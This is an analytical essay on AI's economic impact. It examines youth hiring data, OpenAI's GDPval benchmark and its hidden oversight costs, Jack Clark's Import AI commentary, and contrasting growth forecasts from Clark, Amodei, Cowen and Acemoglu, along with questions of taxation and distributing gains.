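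The evidence for a decline in young people's hiring is therefore fairly good, since it appears in both payroll records and a household survey. The evidence that AI caused it is weaker, because the business cycle and trade policy were also affecting employers in the same years. None of these studies extends past early 2026, so they can't show whether the decline has since deepened or spread to older workers. Massenkoff and McCrory plan to repeat their comparison as new data come in. They chose their measure before any large effect had appeared, which will make it harder for anyone to pick out the occupations that did badly and blame AI afterwards.

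## Tests of AI on professional work and Clark's argument about speed and distribution

Employment records can show an effect of AI only after firms have changed whom they hire. OpenAI tried to anticipate such effects with GDPval, a test of AI models on professional work, which it released in September 2025. Clark led *Import AI* 429 with the test. Later in the issue, he explained what he thinks AI's economic effect depends on and relayed some economists' questions about who would share in the gains.

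### How OpenAI ran the test

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. They are the occupations with the highest total pay in each sector among those that are mostly digital, meaning that at least 60% of the job's tasks in O*NET involve no physical work. Together, the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. They include registered nurses, concierges and police supervisors as well as lawyers, software developers and accountants.

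Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files to consult, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. An expert would need about seven hours on average to complete one.

Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's version with the human's, both unlabeled. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best win-or-tie rate, 47.6%, and OpenAI's own GPT-5 came second with 38.8%. OpenAI had no commercial reason to put a competitor first, which makes the ranking easier to trust. Clark reported both figures but didn't mention in the item that his company makes Claude.

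Clark gave the number of tasks as 1,230, but the paper has 1,320, which matches 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations. He seems to have swapped two digits, and the error makes no difference. A more important limitation is that the win-or-tie rates cover only 220 of the tasks, so any conclusion about a single occupation is based on five tasks.

Graders spent more than an hour on each comparison, yet two of them agreed only 71% of the time. They could also have recognized some models from their output, since OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Claude did especially well on the appearance of its documents and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right.

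### What "100x faster and 100x cheaper" leaves out

Clark thought the models' speed and price mattered more than the quality of their work. He quoted OpenAI's statement that they could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) adds in the next sentence that these figures count only the time the model runs and the fee for using it. They leave out human oversight, repeated attempts and fitting the results into a firm's routines. Clark did not quote this caveat, though Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) included it. The researchers also had no cost estimates for Claude, the model that came first.

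The paper shows how much the omission matters. A human expert took 404 minutes on average over the 220 tasks. GPT-5 took about four and a half, which is 90 times faster. But an expert needed 109 minutes to check the result, and the researchers assumed that in 61% of cases the expert would reject it and do the whole task alone. The expected time is therefore

4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes,

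which is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. Patwardhan and colleagues made the same calculation for four OpenAI models, and also for an expert who keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough. The speeds below are relative to an expert without AI.

| Model | Win rate | Model alone | One try, then check | Repeated tries and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
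| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

Although GPT-4o was the fastest model, it would have slowed experts down, because they would have spent nearly two hours checking work they usually had to redo. Given the time spent checking, even a model whose work was always good enough would make experts only about 3.6 times faster, unless checking got quicker.

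These calculations understate AI's usefulness in some ways. They leave out the time someone would spend checking a human's work. And when other experts looked at the GPT-5 entries that had lost, they most often judged the work usable but not as good. But the calculations also leave out the harm a catastrophic failure could do. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

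### Whether the models could fill these jobs

Clark imagined standing in Washington with a giant sign about the test. He wrote that AI systems were "extremely close to plugging in as being the same as humans" in about 44 economic niches.

GDPval supports Clark's view of the documents AI can produce, but he went too far in treating those documents as whole jobs. A model that matches an experienced professional nearly half the time, on tasks that take most of a working day, can do a lot of office work. However, the professionals had spelled out each task and attached the files. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The test also leaves out physical work, conversations with other people and anything that depends on unwritten knowledge, which together make up much of what a nurse or a concierge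 does.

His prediction that models would soon beat many humans at these tasks quickly came true. In OpenAI's updated results, several models passed 50% and the best reached roughly 74%. Since then the test has become harder to interpret. On a version run by an independent testing company, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The points work like chess ratings, so the older model would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GDPval from its main index, in a revision that moved most of the index to private tests or hidden answers. OpenAI has published the 220 graded tasks, so developers could tune a model to them.

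Models did worse on a newer test with a different standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. Epoch is one small employer with unusual work, but it knew exactly what it wanted from each task, so its test is closer to how a manager would judge an employee than a test that compares two documents.

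GDPval scores have some connection with how businesses use AI. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared 19 kinds of business department, such as research and sales. Use of the most advanced models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That accounts for about 12% of the differences between departments, and with only 19 of them, chance alone would produce a correlation that large more than one time in ten.

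### Clark's two unknowns

Later in issue 429, Clark was more careful. He had taken part in a discussion with American Compass, a think tank, and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market. He concluded that most beliefs about AI's economic effects depend on how fast AI will spread and how capable it will become, and nobody knows either yet.

Clark wrote that AI spreads easily through software development, but he didn't know whether it would spread as fast through regulated industries or physical work. Six months earlier, he had told the economist Tyler Cowen about an obstacle in healthcare, in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025). When his baby has a bump on the head, Clark asks Claude about it while he dials the advice nurse. But he can't give Claude's assessment to Kaiser Permanente, his healthcare provider, and has to go through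 a person before anyone there can decide on a prescription. A more capable model wouldn't remove that obstacle, though new rules on medical data might.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from the sectors where it pays off most rather than from the whole economy. They think OpenAI was mistaken to build GDPval, a general test, around shares of GDP. Their test covers fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate, which GDPval includes. The best model scores 12% on their test. If they are right about revenue, AI companies could earn a lot while most workplaces change slowly.

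To explain why capability matters, Clark described two possible worlds. In one, a dollar spent on AI brings in five dollars of revenue after some effort, and the economy grows fast but stays recognizable. In the other, a dollar brings in a hundred dollars, and "the whole economic system is upended". He wrote that most people building powerful AI were betting on the second.

US GDP is about $30 trillion a year. If firms spent $100 billion on AI, a fivefold return would bring in $500 billion, or 1.7% of GDP, and a hundredfold return would bring in $10 trillion, or a third of GDP. Spending $100 billion is realistic, since US spending on computing for AI reached $219 billion in 2025, according to a paper Clark covered in 2026.

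The example gives a sense of scale, but it is too simple to be a forecast. Revenue is not the same as GDP. If a law firm that uses AI takes $5 million of business from other firms, the economy has not grown by $5 million. Customers would also need $10 trillion to spend. Long before they spent that much, competition would probably push prices down, and much of the benefit would reach people as cheaper services rather than as revenue for firms.

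### Sharing the gains and taxing less work

A return of that kind would also raise the question of who gets the money. Clark approached this question through *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal. They define transformative AI as AI that raises productivity growth to a sustained rate of at least three to five times its historical average. They measure productivity as total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. It has grown by roughly 1% a year in the United States, so the definition requires growth of roughly 3 to 5% a year.

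The paper lists 21 questions in nine groups. They include what happens to wages, whether a few companies could gain too much power, and how people would keep a sense of worth if nobody needed their work. The question Clark picked out as fundamental was how to share the benefits fairly and reform taxes when there may be much less work for people to do.

The US government raises most of its revenue by taxing what people earn. If a firm replaces an employee with software, the government loses the tax on the salary and may have to pay benefits to the former employee. It gains only the tax on any extra profit, which may go to another company or another country.

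Clark replied to the question with "How, indeed?" but didn't propose an answer. He argued that economists who ask such questions probably expect radical change of a kind unseen since the industrial revolution or the reforms in England after the Second World War. The questions are weak evidence of that expectation, because by Clark's own account the paper calls for economists to do research on the assumption that technologists are right about timing, and people can study an assumption without believing it.

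Cowen had suggested to Clark that the law might protect half of today's jobs while AI did most of the hard work, much as a generous welfare state can make people accept free trade. Clark thought there was a high chance of a political movement to freeze jobs in "bureaucratic amber", especially if AI companies and their customers failed to produce examples of good transitions. But he doubted that governments could pick jobs that people would find meaningful.

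### Modest growth and mass unemployment

Clark's growth forecast in the same conversation, recorded in March 2025, was low by the standards of his industry. When Cowen asked how fast the US economy would be growing in ten years, Clark gave 3% as his low case and 5% as his high case. Cowen put the current average at 2.2% and said he heard forecasts of 20 and 30% all the time, which he found absurd. Cowen's own best estimate was that AI would add half a percentage point a year. Clark's high case would still be a large change, because an economy growing at 5% doubles in about 14 years, compared with 32 years at 2.2%.

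Clark reasoned that AI would create a part of the economy that started small and grew very fast, while large sectors such as healthcare would adopt AI slowly. He was also skeptical about physical work. Self-driving cars had made promising progress but then taken years of hard work to spread. He had just read a paper in which robot hands succeeded 60% of the time at best, and said he wouldn't buy a robot butler that held his baby with that accuracy. He said on Conversations with Tyler that he had consistently underestimated AI and might be doing so again.

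Two months later Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave a far more alarming forecast. He told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years.

Both men could be right, because an economy can grow while unemployment rises, but their numbers are hard to reconcile. If unemployment rises from 4% to 20%, the number of people at work falls by about a sixth. For the economy to still grow by 3% a year over five years, each remaining worker would have to produce 39% more by the end, or nearly 7% more every year. US output per worker usually grows by less than 2% a year. If unemployment rises only to 10%, the required increase is about 4.3% a year, which is still very high but more plausible. Clark was also looking ten years ahead, so there could be a bad period that ends before then.

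Clark's own statements are easier to reconcile. In *5 Questions for Jack Clark*, Willison quoted him in early 2025 as expecting AI to match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. His forecast of only 3 to 5% growth in 2035 is consistent with that if AI spreads slowly, as he told Cowen he expected. By September he was calling the speed unknown, which made him less confident but did not contradict his earlier view. His tone had changed more than his argument. He warned in issue 429 that "extremely strange things" would happen to the economy, which gave readers little hint that he had recently forecast growth of 3 to 5%. Growth of 3% would not meet the three economists' definition of transformative AI, which requires productivity alone to grow about that fast, before counting new workers or machines.

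### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects much less than Clark. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* he estimated AI's effect on US productivity over ten years by multiplying three numbers. He took the share of work exposed to AI, 19.9%, from the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within the decade. From early productivity studies, he took an average saving of 27% in labor costs. Labor makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so this saves about 14.4% of the total cost. The result is

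0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07% a year. GDP could rise somewhat more, because firms would also invest in new equipment. But Clark's low case requires about 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, more than ten times as much.

GDPval offers a rough check on Acemoglu's figure of a 27% saving on each task. After counting the cost of checking and redoing its output, GDPval found that GPT-5 made the work 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated tries, a saving of 15 to 39%. Acemoglu's figure is in the middle of that range, so it looks reasonable for the models of 2025. The dispute is mostly about how many tasks AI will take on and how much better it will get.

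Critics reply that Acemoglu assumes AI will stay limited. His 23% figure comes from research on computer vision, his savings figure comes from studies of early language models, and his calculation leaves out AI that speeds up scientific research. If 40% of work were exposed to AI, firms used AI for 70% of that work, and they saved 30% of its total cost, productivity would rise by 8.4% over the decade, close to Clark's low case. These larger inputs are guesses, whereas Acemoglu took his from studies. His estimate is reasonable if AI stays as it was in 2023 and spreads slowly, but it becomes less useful as the models improve.

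### Clark's view in 2026

In issue 459, from 2026, Clark considered whether ordinary statistics were missing the change. The paper he covered, which Korinek co-wrote, estimated that the US "AI economy" was about $250 billion in size in 2025 and growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. Clark noted that Korinek had since joined Anthropic but had done most of the research before that.

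Most of that growth comes from the adjustment for quality. US spending on computing for AI grew 2.4 times, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, while quality-adjusted output grew nearly 24 times on the paper's measure. The remaining factor of about ten reflects better chips and software, which make a given level of performance much cheaper. Falling prices also explain why so little of this growth appears in GDP, since revenue grows far more slowly than the amount of AI people can buy. The estimate is a better guide to how much AI the industry can supply than to how much anyone gains from it, because a customer who gets ten times as many answers for the same money is not ten times better off.

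Clark compared himself to a viewer of *Jaws* who hears the music and wants to shout at the swimmers. He acknowledged that most economic data showed nothing unusual, with low unemployment and decent growth. Yet he wrote that everyone working in AI, himself included, found it impossible to reconcile what the technology could do with a normal economy. A reader objected in a comment on the issue that GDP records what has already happened, so it can show whether the predicted upheaval has arrived but can't warn of it. This is a good objection. Clark's intuition might be right, but it comes from watching the models improve, which tells him little about how fast hospitals or building firms will use them.

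The paper was more concrete about distribution than Clark had been in 2025. It warned that a finance ministry that relied on conventional data for its ten-year forecasts would underestimate the risk of a sudden fall in revenue from taxes on work, and so would be unprepared to respond with tax reform, a public investment fund or some other way of sharing the gains. Clark passed on the paper's proposals for better measurement, including separate national accounts for AI, but he didn't say which taxes he would change or who should own such a fund.
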